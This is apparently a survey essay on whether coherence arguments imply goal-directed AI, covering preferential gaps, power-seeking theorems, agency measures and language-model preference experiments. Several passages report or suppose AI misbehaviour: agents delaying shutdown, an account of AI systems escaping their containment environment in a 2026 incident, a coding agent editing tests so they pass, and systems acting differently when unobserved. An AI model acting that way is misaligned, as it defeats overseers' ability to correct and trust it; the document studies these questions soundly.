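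The analogy is fair to Grace's argument, because she defines a preference partly as something that tends to produce actions favouring certain outcomes across a range of circumstances. This definition still describes behaviour, though it is more demanding than a record of what happened. The example of the couples in the cars makes her point persuasive because we already know that people have conflicting wishes. For an AI system, we would need evidence that its behaviour comes from something similar.

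### Agents that leave some comparisons open

The creature with the coloured balls could also stop losing balls without deciding how many blue balls a red one is worth. If it remembers giving up fifteen blue balls for the red one, it can refuse to trade it away for fewer than fifteen. It may still have no view on whether a red ball is worth eleven blue ones or fourteen.

The philosopher Elliott Thornley generalised this idea in *There are no coherence theorems* (2023). He examined the theorems people cite for the first step of the coherence argument and found that none shows that an agent must either maximise expected utility or choose a dominated strategy. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem isn't about losses. *Dutch book arguments* show that people whose degrees of belief break the rules of probability will accept bets that are certain to lose money overall, but these arguments place no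 limits on preferences. The complete class theorem concerns dominated choices, but it assumes that the agent's preferences are complete and transitive.

Thornley thinks an advanced agent could do without the completeness axiom. Such an agent could have a *preferential gap* between two options, meaning that it neither prefers one nor is indifferent between them. We can distinguish a gap from indifference by slightly improving one option. Someone who is indifferent between two pots of ten one-dollar bills will choose whichever pot gets an eleventh. But someone who can't choose between a Fabergé egg and their long-lost wedding album may still be unable to choose when the egg comes with a dollar. If so, they have a preferential gap, because an indifferent person would take the egg and the dollar.

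Such a gap seems to expose an agent to losses. Suppose an agent has the egg and a dollar. It swaps them for the album, then swaps the album for the egg alone. Neither swap goes against its preferences, but it has lost a dollar. Thornley answers that the agent can avoid this by never choosing an option worse than one it has already turned down. Under this rule, the agent keeps the album, because it has already turned down the egg with a dollar and so won't accept the egg without one.

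The rule would be of little use if it sometimes forced the agent to act against its own preferences. Thornley shows that it never does if the agent's strict preferences are transitive, it knows which offers are coming and it can predict its own later choices. Suppose the agent has passed up A, and the rule forbids B because B is worse than A. The rule would force a bad choice only if the remaining option, C, were worse than B. By transitivity, C would then also be worse than A. But an agent that foresaw a choice between two options worse than A would have taken A.

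This is compatible with Shah's result that every policy maximises some utility function, because Thornley and Shah count outcomes differently. Thornley's outcomes are the egg, the album and the dollar, and no set of utilities for these can represent a preferential gap. Shah's utility function also depends on the path, so "the egg alone, after turning down the egg and a dollar" can have a lower utility than "the egg alone". Thornley's agent therefore maximises expected utility in Shah's sense, which covers every policy, but not in the narrower sense that would let us predict its choices from a fixed value for each object.

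One of several replies from defenders of completeness is the philosopher Johan Gustafsson's argument that what it is rational to choose now depends only on what can still happen. If so, the album's owner has no reason to refuse the egg merely because a dollar was once on offer. Thornley answers that the coherence argument is a prediction about what AI systems will do. Even if a perfectly rational agent would ignore its past, an AI system with a memory might not, and using that memory saves it money.

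An agent with gaps in its preferences can miss gains as well as make loss-making swaps. Suppose it has only the egg, which it can swap for the album, and it can then swap the album for the egg and a dollar. John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, had earlier suggested that agents with gaps should trade only for things they strictly prefer. Thornley notes that such an agent would refuse the album and never get the dollar. Thornley's own rule depends on which options the agent has already turned down, so it doesn't require the first swap either. An agent that knows the offers in advance can solve this by comparing whole plans and rejecting any that ends with something worse than another plan would give it.

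Wentworth and David Lorell made a stronger reply later in 2023, in *Why Not Subagents?* They treat an agent with gaps as a committee whose members can each veto a change, and argue that the members would gain by making a deal. Suppose half of the opportunities give the first member 10 units of utility and take 1 from the second, while the other half do the reverse. The committee vetoes them all and gains nothing. If the members agree in advance to accept them all, each gains (10 − 1)/2 = 4.5 per opportunity on average. The committee then acts as if it were maximising the sum of the members' utilities, at least for these opportunities. This is a good reason to expect some gaps to close. But the argument assumes that the agent resembles a committee whose members can measure their gains, which may not be true of someone torn between an egg and an album. It also assumes that the agent knows roughly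 which opportunities will arise.

Shah thought the title went too far, and offered what he called a fairly boring coherence theorem. If an agent can always say how much it would pay to move from one possible world to another, and cannot lose money through any series of moves, then its preferences are not circular. Thornley replied that this rules out circular preferences but doesn't make the agent an expected utility maximiser. Shah himself noted that an agent with an answer for every pair of worlds already has complete preferences. By the end they disagreed mainly about what counts as a coherence theorem and how new the criticism was.

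If the coherence argument had shown that advanced agents must have complete preferences, there would be little point in trying to train them to have incomplete ones. In *The Shutdown Problem* (2024), Thornley proposed training AI agents to have preferential gaps between being shut down at different times. Such an agent might prefer making more money to making less before a given shutdown time, but have no preference between an early shutdown and a late one. If it still has no preference after either option is slightly improved, it has no reason to spend money on delaying its shutdown. Whether developers can train such agents, and keep them that way, is an empirical question.

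The philosopher Adam Bales concluded in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?* (2023) that the argument from exploitation fails, though in a way that helps to show how we should model AI systems. One gap in the argument is that a system needs to avoid only the losses that its surroundings threaten. If nobody offers the three taxi rides, a traveller with circular preferences loses nothing, so the traveller has no reason to change them and a training process has no losses to correct. The argument therefore needs a premise about which offers a system will receive, or about how thoroughly it prepares for offers that it never receives.

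### Do most goals favour keeping options open?

An agent with complete preferences needn't be dangerous. The second half of the coherence argument therefore needs some claim about which goals AI systems will have, or a proof that their goals hardly matter. In *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (2016), Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares assumed that extra resources let the agent achieve strictly higher utility. If the agent also doesn't care what happens in the region where people live, its best plan uses up that region's resources. But the first assumption excludes the twitching robot, which gains nothing from resources, and the second excludes any agent that cares about people even slightly.

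*Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021), by Alexander Turner and colleagues including Shah, replaced these assumptions with one about typical goals. Suppose a robot can either switch itself off or enter a hall and then stay permanently in one of three rooms. Each of the four final states gets a reward drawn independently from the same continuous distribution. A robot that cares about the long run goes to the state with the highest reward. Each state is equally likely to have it, so the robot has a 3/4 chance of entering the hall. With 99 rooms, the chance is 99%.

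Their theorems extend this reasoning to more complicated environments. They show that most reward functions, in a precise sense, favour keeping options open, though some make switching off or twitching the best policy. With three rooms, there are 24 ways to assign four different rewards to the four states, and the off state gets the highest reward in only 6 of them. Turner and colleagues avoid the emptiness of Shah's construction because they count reward functions instead of looking for one that fits.

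The count depends on what we treat as an outcome. Suppose the robot can choose among a hundred moments to switch off, and we count each as a different final state. Its chance of entering the hall falls to 3 in 103, or about 3%. If we assign random utilities to sequences of commands instead of final states, the preference for options can disappear. Say the robot's computer issues two more left-or-right commands after the first choice, whether or not the motors are on. Four sequences then begin with switching off and four begin with entering the hall, so the robot is equally likely to choose either. Distinguishing outcomes finely made every policy optimal for some utility function, and here it also removes the robot's tendency to stay on.

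The main objection is that the goals of trained systems aren't random draws. Developers choose what to reward, and training favours some goals over others. If training makes "off" the best state w times as often as it makes any one room the best, then with n rooms the chance of entering the hall is n/(n + w). For three rooms, a weight of 3 lowers the chance to a half, but for 99 rooms it takes a weight of 99. Turner acknowledged that real reward functions might not come from the distributions in the theorems, but thought the results still show what pressures optimisation creates. They do show that the many ways of staying on can outweigh a mild bias towards stopping. But to predict what a trained system will do, we need to know the bias, as with the counting argument for scheming.

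Training can also lead a program to take resources for reasons that have little to do with random goals. A commenter on Shah's post pointed out that superhuman chess and Go programs don't shut down other programs to get more computing power. Another commenter described how training could lead one to do so. A program that explores many lines of play early in a game can fill the computer's memory. The operating system may respond by closing other programs, which leaves more memory for the search, so the program plays better and training reinforces the habit. The program never represents the other programs or has a goal of closing them. The first commenter replied that this prediction came from knowing how operating systems manage memory. No theorem about utility maximisers would have drawn attention to the problem, which the commenter said the programmer could prevent with a memory limit.

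Dmitri Gallow's *Instrumental Divergence* (2024) found that even agents with randomly selected desires would lean towards options that leave less to chance, options that preserve their present desires and options that give them more choices later.

The first of these tendencies comes from averaging. Suppose an agent can take one prize for certain or enter one of two lotteries, each of which pays one of two other prizes with equal probability. We draw the utilities of all five prizes from the same bell curve. A lottery's expected utility is the average of two utilities, so it is extremely high or low less often than the certain prize's utility. The certain prize is therefore the best option about 37% of the time, and each lottery about 32%. Without the tendency, each option would be best 33% of the time. Gallow didn't find a similar general tendency towards acquiring resources or self-improvement,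 and concluded that the tendencies he did find give at best weak support to the view that superintelligence will probably be catastrophic.

Christian Tarsney was somewhat more sympathetic in *Will Artificial Agents Pursue Power by Default?* (2025). He found some truth in the claim that power is useful for most goals, but thought it might not predict much, because we often can't say which option gives more power without knowing what the agent wants. For example, a laboratory gives more power to someone who wants to cure a disease, and a seat in parliament to someone who wants to change the law. The claim is more useful for agents with a good chance of absolute or nearly absolute power, because an agent that could bring about any outcome would need neither a laboratory nor a seat, whatever it wanted.

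For his result to hold, Tarsney has to exclude the uniform utility function, which rates every outcome the same, because an agent with that function gains nothing from power. Excluding it is reasonable, but it assumes that the agent cares about something, which was Shah's missing step. Even an agent that cares about something may not gain from power if outcomes include how they came about. For example, an agent that wants people to govern themselves would defeat its purpose by taking power from them, however much it could do for them afterwards.

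| Added premise | What follows | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Only differences that somebody is likely to care about count | Some wasteful behaviour fits no utility function that values what was wasted | Who writes the list of differences |
| The system has conflicting internal preferences and can change | Some pressure towards less wasteful pursuit of its goals | How strong the pressure is, and whether the system has preferences |
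| The system must compare every pair of options | Together with the other axioms, a utility function | Why a system with a memory would need to |
| Goals are spread evenly over final states | Most goals favour keeping options open | Which goals training produces |

### The renewed exchange of 2026

The discussion under Shah's post, *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior*, resumed in 2026, and this time the missing premise was about training. Yudkowsky objected that Shah's construction misses how the argument works in practice. If an AI system pays to trade fruit in a circle, someone could say that it prefers histories with circular trades. But in *reinforcement learning*, developers reward a system according to how well it does, and a system that goes in circles scores lower. Yudkowsky argued that training would therefore eliminate any such preference for arbitrary histories.

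His evidence was the July 2026 incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data sets. On his account, AI systems hacked their way out of the environment meant to contain them. He thought systems with arbitrary preferences about each small step would have been too incoherent to do this.

One commenter replied that the argument has two parts, first that the system cares about the results of its actions, and second that a very capable system of this kind will behave dangerously. Shah had argued that the second part isn't enough on its own. The commenter accepted that training on results is a valid argument for the first part, and expected powerful future systems to care almost exclusively about results. But that argument depends on a prediction about how developers will train AI, not on coherence, and the commenter thought Yudkowsky had tended to assume it in his earlier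 writing without defending it.

Another participant thought that Shah's title was false and had misled many people, although the post made a sound narrower point. This participant counted arguments like Yudkowsky's about training as "coherence arguments", and thought that these often do imply goal-directed behaviour. The other commenter thought that people had always used the term for the narrower claim about what follows once a system cares about outcomes. So much of the disagreement was about whether the premise about training was part of the coherence argument or an addition to it.

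They also disagreed about a case unrelated to AI, in which pupils in a classroom stock market don't care about making money and only want the prices to show their favourite funny numbers. Anyone who did want money would find easy profits everywhere, though coherence arguments imply that we shouldn't expect this. The reply was that these pupils would soon run out of money, and traders who behaved coherently would then dominate the market. This explains real markets well because they give more influence to whoever makes money. But if the teacher hands out new play money every morning, the pupils can keep setting prices to their funny numbers all term.

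Training resembles the market in this respect, so Yudkowsky's argument is strong where a preference reduces reward and weaker where it doesn't. If two routes to a result are equally quick, training that rewards only results doesn't select against a habit of taking the one on the left. Developers can also reward the way a system gets a result. Suppose a coding agent earns 1 point for passing all the tests, and reviewers deduct 2 points whenever it edits the tests to make them pass. Cheating then earns −1, so training favours an agent with a preference over histories, one that treats "passed honestly" and "passed by cheating" as different outcomes.

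The Hugging Face incident is better evidence for the premise about training than any of the theorems, because it concerns what trained systems did. If Yudkowsky's description is right, at least some of them can keep working towards a result through obstacles their developers meant to be impassable. One incident doesn't show how many trained systems are like this, whether they would pursue the same results in very different circumstances, or how well penalties for bad methods would work on a system that can tell when nobody is checking.

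## Measures of agency since 2018 that some systems fail

Even if training tends to produce AI systems that pursue results, we still need to test whether a particular system does, and which results it pursues. Such a test is informative only if some systems fail it.

In 2000 the computer scientists Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell published algorithms for *inverse reinforcement learning*, which works out an agent's reward function from its behaviour. They noted that a constant reward makes every policy optimal, so it fits any behaviour, just as assigning equal utility to every basket of goods fits any purchases. Banning constant rewards doesn't help much, because Shah's construction still fits every policy.

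### Goals, mistakes and beliefs

Real agents also make mistakes, so someone who loses at chess may have wanted to win and played badly, or wanted to lose and played well. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) describes a person by a reward function and a *planner*, which turns the reward function into a policy and contains all the person's biases and errors. Any reward function fits any policy if we choose the right planner, since a planner can produce the same policy for every reward function. Watching a person in many environments would narrow down their reward function if we knew they always acted optimally, but not if we also had to work out their mistakes.

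We might hope that the simplest explanation is the right one. Armstrong and Mindermann show that three silly explanations are always among the simplest:

- The person wants nothing, and the planner produces their policy anyway.
- The person wants to do exactly what they do, and the planner takes the action with the highest immediate reward.
- The person wants to avoid exactly what they do, and the planner takes the action with the lowest immediate reward.

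Some explanations of a policy as a planner applied to a reward function are only a few bits longer than the policy's shortest description. No such explanation can be much shorter than that description, because running the planner on the reward function produces the policy.

A sensible explanation probably needs more bits, because it has to specify details such as how much an irrelevant number influences what someone will pay for chocolate, and why it has less effect on what they will pay for wine. Suppose the policy takes 1,000 bits, a silly explanation takes 1,010 and the sensible one takes 1,200. The universal prior then favours the silly explanation by 2¹⁹⁰ to 1. Armstrong and Mindermann offer only informal arguments that sensible explanations are longer, but another of their results doesn't depend on this. Reversing both the reward function and the planner gives an explanation of about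 the same length that fits equally well. For example, a chess champion could want to win and pick good moves, or want to lose and pick the moves that are worst for losing.

They conclude that we need what they call normative assumptions, about which goals are plausible and what counts as a mistake. People seem to share many of these assumptions, since they often agree about what somebody is trying to do, but they don't share all of them. When the psychologists Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky asked people which of the Allais choices was rational, the answers differed, and some people changed their minds after hearing an argument.

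Ascribing beliefs to a system gives a theory more freedom to fit its behaviour. In *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025) express Dennett's idea mathematically by ascribing to a system an imagined environment that sometimes signals success, though the system may not be able to see the signal. The ascription is acceptable if the system's policy maximises the chance of at least one success in that environment. Every system has at least one acceptable ascription, because we can imagine an environment where success is certain whatever the system does.

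We could also require that no other policy does as well. McGregor and colleagues proved that a policy meets this stricter condition for some environment exactly when it involves no chance. For any such policy, we can imagine an environment in which one departure from it makes success impossible forever. A random policy can't be the only best one, because the fixed policies it mixes must do equally well. So the stricter condition excludes the robot that twitches at random but accepts a rock.

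Their framework also shows how closely ascribed beliefs depend on ascribed goals. Suppose a system has a 90% chance of succeeding at a first step. It enters room X if it succeeds and room Y if it fails, but it can't tell the rooms apart. Pressing A brings success in X, and pressing B brings success in Y. A system that needs only one success should press B, because if it is in X it has already succeeded. We can therefore describe it as certain that it is in Y, although the evidence gives this a probability of only 10%. McGregor and colleagues acknowledge that their framework can't identify which acceptable ascriptions are useful. Dennett's account relied on usefulness to exclude the lectern.

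### Comparing a goal with an input–output rule

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, had already proposed a way to measure usefulness. They describe a system in two ways. As an *agent*, it pursues some goal, usually taking a best action but sometimes making an error. As a *device*, it follows a rule that gives an output for each input. They start with equal odds and apply Bayes' rule:

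P(agent | behaviour) = P(behaviour | agent) / [P(behaviour | agent) + P(behaviour | device)].

Each probability on the right is an average over many possible goals or rules, and the universal version of the method gives more weight to those with shorter descriptions.

Suppose the shortest goal-based description of a robot's movements takes 25 bits, including the bits added for its errors, while the shortest input–output rule takes 40. If we ignore longer descriptions, the odds in favour of an agent are 2⁻²⁵ to 2⁻⁴⁰, which is 2¹⁵ to 1, or 32,768 to 1.

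Suppose a robot has no such goal but follows a 40-bit rule. We can still wrap the rule in a utility function that gives 1 to whatever the rule prescribes. This function has to contain the rule, so it takes 40 bits plus, say, 5 for the wrapping, and the odds are 32 to 1 in favour of a device. People who think that utility functions can describe everything have correctly pointed out that a wrapper makes a description only slightly longer, but in this comparison even a slight increase in length favours the device.

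A constant utility function doesn't shorten the description either. An agent indifferent between four moves picks each with probability 1/4, so describing its behaviour takes 2 bits per move, the same as listing the moves.

Orseau and colleagues tried a simplified version on a triangle moving around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. As an agent, the triangle wants to reach one of the balloons. As a device, it reacts to whatever is in front of it and to its own last move. Converted into bits, their results include the following:

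| What the triangle does | Bits as a device | Bits as an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles for 25 steps | 26 | 54 |
| Goes straight to a balloon | 26 | 16 |
| Reaches a balloon in 66 steps when 36 would do | 121 | 104 |
| Heads for one balloon, then goes to another (agents keep one goal) | 93 | 133 |
| The same path (agents may change goals) | 93 | 44 |
| Moves at random for 100 steps | 204 | 208 |

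A triangle that runs in circles fails the test for agency, and one that takes a very inefficient route to a balloon passes. The triangle that changes direction counts as a device if agents must keep one goal, and as an agent if they may change goals. Letting agents change goals doesn't make everything an agent, because each change takes extra bits to describe, but someone has to decide whether to allow such changes.

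The choice of language matters too. If devices include every program, one of them is an interpreter that reads a goal and computes how to achieve it, so a device description never has to be longer than the goal-based description plus this interpreter. If the interpreter takes 10 bits, a 25-bit agent can't beat the best device by more than 2¹⁰ to 1. The example with 25 and 40 bits is possible only if the interpreter takes at least 15 bits.

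To weaken this effect, Orseau and colleagues suggest penalising device programs for their running time as well as their length. This penalty doesn't apply to agents' planning, so almost anything might now look like an agent. To compensate, they propose, for example, counting the bits in an agent's goal twice. If all 25 bits in the example describe the goal and the device's penalty is still 40 bits, the agent's penalty rises to 50 bits and the odds become 1,024 to 1 in favour of a device.

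The alignment researcher Adam Shimi called this penalty ad hoc because it counts against genuine goals as well as contrived ones. Shimi also objected that the experiment worked because Orseau and colleagues had picked four sensible goals by hand. Shimi expected that if every goal were allowed, trivial ones such as a constant reward would predict behaviour best. This seems wrong about constant rewards, which predict no better than chance under Orseau and colleagues' formula. But the hand-picked list is a real limitation, because a triangle that pursued something other than a balloon could look like a device.

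Shimi's best objection is that the test may classify a weak chess player as a device. An average player facing a grandmaster is obviously trying to win, but misses threats and has false beliefs about the position. The agents in this test instead play the best move with an occasional random slip. This is the planner problem again. Orseau and colleagues avoid it by assuming a particular kind of planner, and the analyst also has to choose the possible goals, the possible devices and the weight of each.

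### Changing the world and watching the response

In *Discovering Agents* (2022), Kenton, Kumar and colleagues object that Orseau's approach considers only what a system does. Such a test might count a rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe as an agent with the goal of stopping the water, because the rock is perfectly placed to do so. They add that compression can't detect an agent that makes a single yes-or-no decision, because one bit can't be shortened.

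"Discovering Agents" defines agents as systems that would change their policy if their actions affected the world differently. A company meets this definition if it would set a different price on learning that its customers had become more sensitive to prices. A rock in a pipe does not, because it would stay the same size if the pipe were wider.

Their main example is a mouse standing on ice between two squares. It moves in the direction it chooses 75% of the time and slips the other way 25% of the time. The cheese has a 90% chance of being on the right. If the mouse chooses right, its chance of getting the cheese is 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 70%, and if it chooses left, its chance is 30%. If we change the ice so that the mouse slips 75% of the time, the two chances swap, and a mouse that has learned about the change should choose left.

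Further changes reveal what the mouse wants for its own sake. If we make the cheese independent of where the mouse ends up, the mouse no longer has a reason to care how slippery the ice is, so its position was only a means to the cheese. We can also check that the mouse's response depends on having an effect. If its choice no longer influences anything, the mouse should stop adjusting that choice to the cheese's location. A wooden door that sticks in damp climates fails this check, because it would swell even if swelling had no effect on anything else.

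Whether a system passes can depend on what we count as part of it. A thermostat rewired to an air conditioner doesn't adapt, so it isn't an agent by itself. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the air conditioner, so the thermostat and its designers together are an agent. Kenton and colleagues similarly argue that a trained policy with fixed parameters generally isn't an agent, while the training process that produced it is. However, a trained system that could notice a change and adjust during a task would pass without retraining, even with fixed parameters.

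Kenton and colleagues apply their test to an earlier proposal by Tom Everitt, one of Kenton's co-authors, and other researchers. The proposal was to reward a recommender system for the clicks that a model of its user predicts, instead of for real clicks, so that the system would have no incentive to change the user's opinions. Kenton and colleagues point out that if engineers train the user model on past clicks, a change in how people react to recommendations will change the model, and then the recommendations. By their test, the system could therefore be influencing opinions in a goal-directed way.

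Kenton and colleagues proved that their procedure correctly identifies the decisions and goals in a system, but only under strong assumptions. Any agents present must respond optimally to every change, and experimenters must be able to make a very wide range of changes and let the agents learn about them. Without these assumptions, the procedure can find agents that aren't there. The analyst must also choose which variables to include and whether the system's creators count as part of it.

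In *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026) point out that describing something as an agent with a constant utility function makes no real predictions, so it can't make false ones. They therefore define a *non-trivial agent* as one that responds rationally to its utility function and whose rule for turning inputs into actions differs between at least two sets of circumstances. A thermostat doesn't meet this definition, because its output changes with the temperature but its rule stays the same.

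This extra condition excludes anything that never adapts, but it doesn't restrict the utility function. The wooden door responds differently to a push after the climate changes. With a constant utility function, every response is rational, so the door would be a non-trivial agent. The definition becomes harder to meet once the analyst chooses a utility function under which some responses would be irrational.

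Jørgensen and colleagues simulate five countries with 1,000 citizens in total, who vote on how much their country should pollute. They model each country as one agent with a particular form of utility function, then change the citizens' preferences and see whether the model predicts the countries' new decisions. When the median vote decides, the model's error is 89% smaller than that of a baseline that always predicts the original decisions. When a randomly chosen citizen decides, the model's error is 9% larger than the baseline's. So a country can fail to be a collective agent even though each of its citizens is an agent.

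Conversely, they proved that if none of a system's parts ever changes its rule, then under certain conditions the whole system isn't a non-trivial agent either. One condition is that the description of the whole keeps all the information about its inputs, so this result also depends on the analyst's choice of description.

### A score for goal-directedness

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, give a score instead of a yes-or-no answer. They ask how much better we can predict a system's actions by assuming that it is pursuing a given utility function than by guessing at random. Since even a goal-directed system may be incompetent, they consider every level of success it could have. For each level, they take the most random policy that achieves it, which avoids assuming anything else about the system. The score uses whichever of these policies predicts best:

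score = average of [log₂(predicted probability of the action) − log₂(1 / number of options)].

Suppose a mouse sees cheese on its left or right, with equal probability, and goes towards it 80% of the time. The best prediction gives "towards the cheese" a probability of 80%, and the score is about 0.28 bits. (MacDermott and colleagues use natural logarithms and get 0.19.) A mouse that always goes towards the cheese scores 1 bit, the maximum for one decision between two options.

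A mouse that always turns right is predictable, but it scores 0 for wanting cheese because it reaches the cheese only half the time. Every system scores 0 for a constant utility function, which doesn't help predict behaviour, and for any utility function whose value its actions can't affect. Multiplying the utilities by ten doesn't change the score.

A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 1 bit. MacDermott and colleagues accept this because a mouse is unlikely to fail so perfectly by accident, and they suggest adding a minus sign to the score if we want to distinguish the two mice. Their method can't fully solve the reversal problem that Armstrong and Mindermann found, but it does show that the cheese matters to the mouse.

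When we don't know a system's goal, we can calculate the score for each utility function in a class and take the highest. The result then depends on the class. If it includes functions that reward exactly what the system does, every system that doesn't act at random gets the maximum score. Orseau's comparison penalises such wrappers for the extra bits they take, but this score doesn't, so the analyst has to keep them out of the class. Scores for different tasks are also hard to compare, because the maximum rises with the number of decisions. A system that makes 20 decisions between two options can score up to 20 bits.

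### What success reveals about beliefs

If we already know a system's goal, we can infer something about its beliefs from its successes. *Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) proves that we can recover a model of cause and effect from the choices of an agent that copes with many changes to its environment. The model is exact if the agent always makes the best possible decision, and if the agent falls slightly short of this, the error grows roughly in proportion to the shortfall.

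A representation theorem can also supply beliefs to go with someone's choices. Leonard Savage's, for example, derives a utility function and beliefs from choices that satisfy certain axioms, but those beliefs may be completely false. Richens and Everitt instead assume that the agent does well in the real environment after every one of these changes, so the model its choices reflect has to be approximately true.

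One limitation is the assumption that the agent's decision can't change the parts of the environment that determine its success. A doctor choosing between two treatments may satisfy this assumption, but a robot crossing a room doesn't, because each step changes where it is. Richens, Everitt and David Abel dealt with longer tasks in *General agents contain world models* (2025). They showed that if an agent can achieve a large enough range of multi-step goals, we can calculate from its policy how likely each action is to lead to each result.

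For example, we could let the agent choose between making a door open at most k times in 100 attempts and making it open more than k times. If the agent switches from the second goal to the first when k reaches about 70, its choices imply that an attempt works about 70% of the time. Levine explains that the error shrinks with the square root of the number of sub-goals the agent can chain together, so chains 100 times as long make the estimate about 10 times as accurate. The method works even for agents that usually fail at such long tasks.

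*General agents contain world models* proves that an agent that cares only about its next reward can be optimal without learning how likely its actions are to lead to each new state, because it doesn't need to know what happens after that reward. Optimal behaviour therefore isn't enough to show that an agent has a world model, and whether it must have one depends largely on the range of goals it can achieve.

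The agent also "contains" a world model only in the weak sense that we can compute the model from the agent's policy. Even an enormous lookup table with the right action for every goal would contain one. As in the earlier theorem, the analyst has to know what the agent is trying to achieve in each test. If a program takes its goals as instructions, the analyst has to assume that it tries to follow them.

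### Predicting an agent in a new setting

An agent may surprise us in a new situation even if we know its goal. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) work out how much we can predict under generous assumptions. They assume that we can observe everything the agent did in training and what happened as a result. They also assume that the agent correctly predicts the effects of its decisions in training, and always does what it expects to work best.

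Their example is a medical AI that chooses between two treatments. Suppose there are five equally common kinds of patient, and doctors now want to use the AI for patients who also take a new drug that gives everyone good blood pressure. The table shows how many of the five kinds each treatment cures.

| Situation | Treatment A | Treatment B |
|---|---|---|
| In training, the 2 kinds with good blood pressure | 1 | 2 |
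| In training, the 3 kinds with poor blood pressure | 1 | 1 |
| All 5 on the new drug, according to one model | 1 | 4 |
| All 5 on the new drug, according to another model | 4 | 2 |

Both models fit everything that happened in training. They differ on the three kinds of patient whose blood pressure the drug would change, because people who have good blood pressure naturally may differ in other ways from people who get it from a drug. An AI with the first model will now choose B and one with the second will choose A, although the two behaved identically in training.

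Bellot and colleagues derived an exact condition for when we can rule out a decision. In this example, we could rule out treatment A if more than two thirds of the patients in training had had good blood pressure, assuming the same cure rates within each group. With only 40%, we can't, because too much depends on patients whose response to the drug nobody has seen. Evidence from additional environments narrows the range of possible models and can let us predict more decisions. But if we and the AI know only that something about blood pressure will change, not how, no amount of past behaviour in the original setting rules out any decision.

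These results assume that the AI wants what its training rewarded. Bellot and colleagues also consider an AI that pursues its own substitute, such as a slightly different idea of health. If the substitute nearly always agrees with the intended measure in training, the AI's past behaviour still puts some limits on what it could prefer in the new setting. Past behaviour puts no limits on those preferences if we assume nothing about how the substitute and the intended measure are related, as in the debate about scheming.

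An AI's behaviour doesn't reveal all of its beliefs, even if we know its goal. Bellot and colleagues defined a decision as fair if its expected utility would have been the same had the person belonged to a different group. They proved that behaviour can never reveal whether an AI believes its decisions are fair in this sense, because some model on which they are fair always fits the behaviour. Behaviour does put limits on how much harm the AI could believe it is causing, where harm means that the person would have been better off under a different decision.

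They see these limits as a reason to study AI systems' world models directly, or to design systems whose world models people can inspect. An inspector of the medical AI would need to find out what it predicts the new drug will do for patients with poor blood pressure. A trial on those patients would show the drug's actual effect, but we would still have to check that the AI had learned the result.

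## Experiments on language models from 2023 to 2026: do fitted goals predict new choices?

Researchers can test a language model more thoroughly than they can test a shopper, because they can ask it thousands of questions and change one detail at a time. Whether its answers are evidence of a goal depends on how a system without a goal would have answered. Several experiments since 2023 include that comparison, and the results of some count against the idea that models have stable utilities.

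### Budgets and prices

*The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2023) used economists' GARP test to check whether a utility function that favours more goods could explain GPT-3.5-Turbo's purchases. In each task the model had 100 points to spend on two goods, such as meat and tomatoes. A run consisted of 25 tasks at different prices, and it passed if one such function could explain all 25 purchases. The model did 100 runs for each of four kinds of goods: foods, risky assets, money now or in a month, and money for oneself or for someone else. Between 81 and 95 runs out of 100 passed, depending on the kind of goods, while 99.9% of simulated shoppers who chose at random failed.

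The model was also more consistent than the people who took the same test. On Afriat's index, where 1 means no contradictions, people averaged between 0.963 and 0.985 and the model at least 0.997. But its consistency depended on how Chen and colleagues presented the task. They tried giving prices in points per unit instead of units per point. They also tried listing 11 baskets to choose from.

| Average score on Afriat's index | Risk | Time | Sharing | Food |
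|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original version | 0.998 | 0.997 | 0.997 | 0.999 |
| Price per unit | 0.901 | 0.884 | 0.698 | 0.894 |
| Eleven listed baskets | 0.843 | 0.908 | 0.871 | 0.780 |

People became less consistent too, but the model's scores fell further. Giving prices per unit leaves the budget unchanged, so a utility function over the goods should lead to the same purchases. Instead, the model almost stopped responding to the prices of the risky assets. Chen and colleagues suggest that it may have relied on phrases common in its training text, such as "50-50 split". One utility function could fit both versions only if the wording of the price counted as part of the good.

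Even a one-line program can pass this test. One that spends 50 points on each good, whatever the prices, passes every time because its choices maximise the product of the two quantities. GPT-3.5-Turbo wasn't following this rule, since it shifted its spending towards the cheaper good.

*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) starts from a mathematical equivalence. When a language model has to answer with one token, such as the label of an option, it gives each label a score and converts the scores into probabilities. A standard economic model of noisy choice converts utilities into probabilities in the same way. So we can always interpret the scores on a single menu as utilities, whatever the language model chooses. This interpretation rules out any behaviour only if an option must keep its utility when the menu or an irrelevant detail changes. The paper finds that language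 models are coherent about the economic content of their choices but also respond to economically irrelevant features. It tests its method on an open-source model trained to have a known utility function, at two levels of risk aversion. The method recovered both levels from menus that the model hadn't seen in training.

Other tests require more than a consistent ranking. If a model's answers value one flat at $100 a month more than a second, and the second at $50 more than a third, they should value the first at $150 more than the third. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026) checks whether one stable utility function measured in dollars could reproduce a model's average judgments, and reports that none could. This requirement is much stricter than GARP, so a model could fail it and still have a consistent ranking.

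*Revealed Rationality* (2026) proposes using GARP to train models as well as to evaluate them. This training may make models more reliable at shopping tasks. But a model that has learned to pass the test would pass it whatever other goals it had learned, so its consistency would be weaker evidence that it had developed goals of its own.

### A utility for each of 500 outcomes

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, studied a much wider range of preferences. They listed 500 outcomes, including receiving a kayak, a 10% fall in global poverty and an asteroid impact. They showed 23 language models two outcomes at a time, asked which one the model would prefer, and accepted only "A" or "B". Because models don't always give the same answer, they asked most questions ten times and in both orders.

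They then fitted two numbers to each outcome, a mean utility μ and a variance σ² that allows for inconsistent answers. The predicted probability of choosing x over y is

P(x over y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y))),

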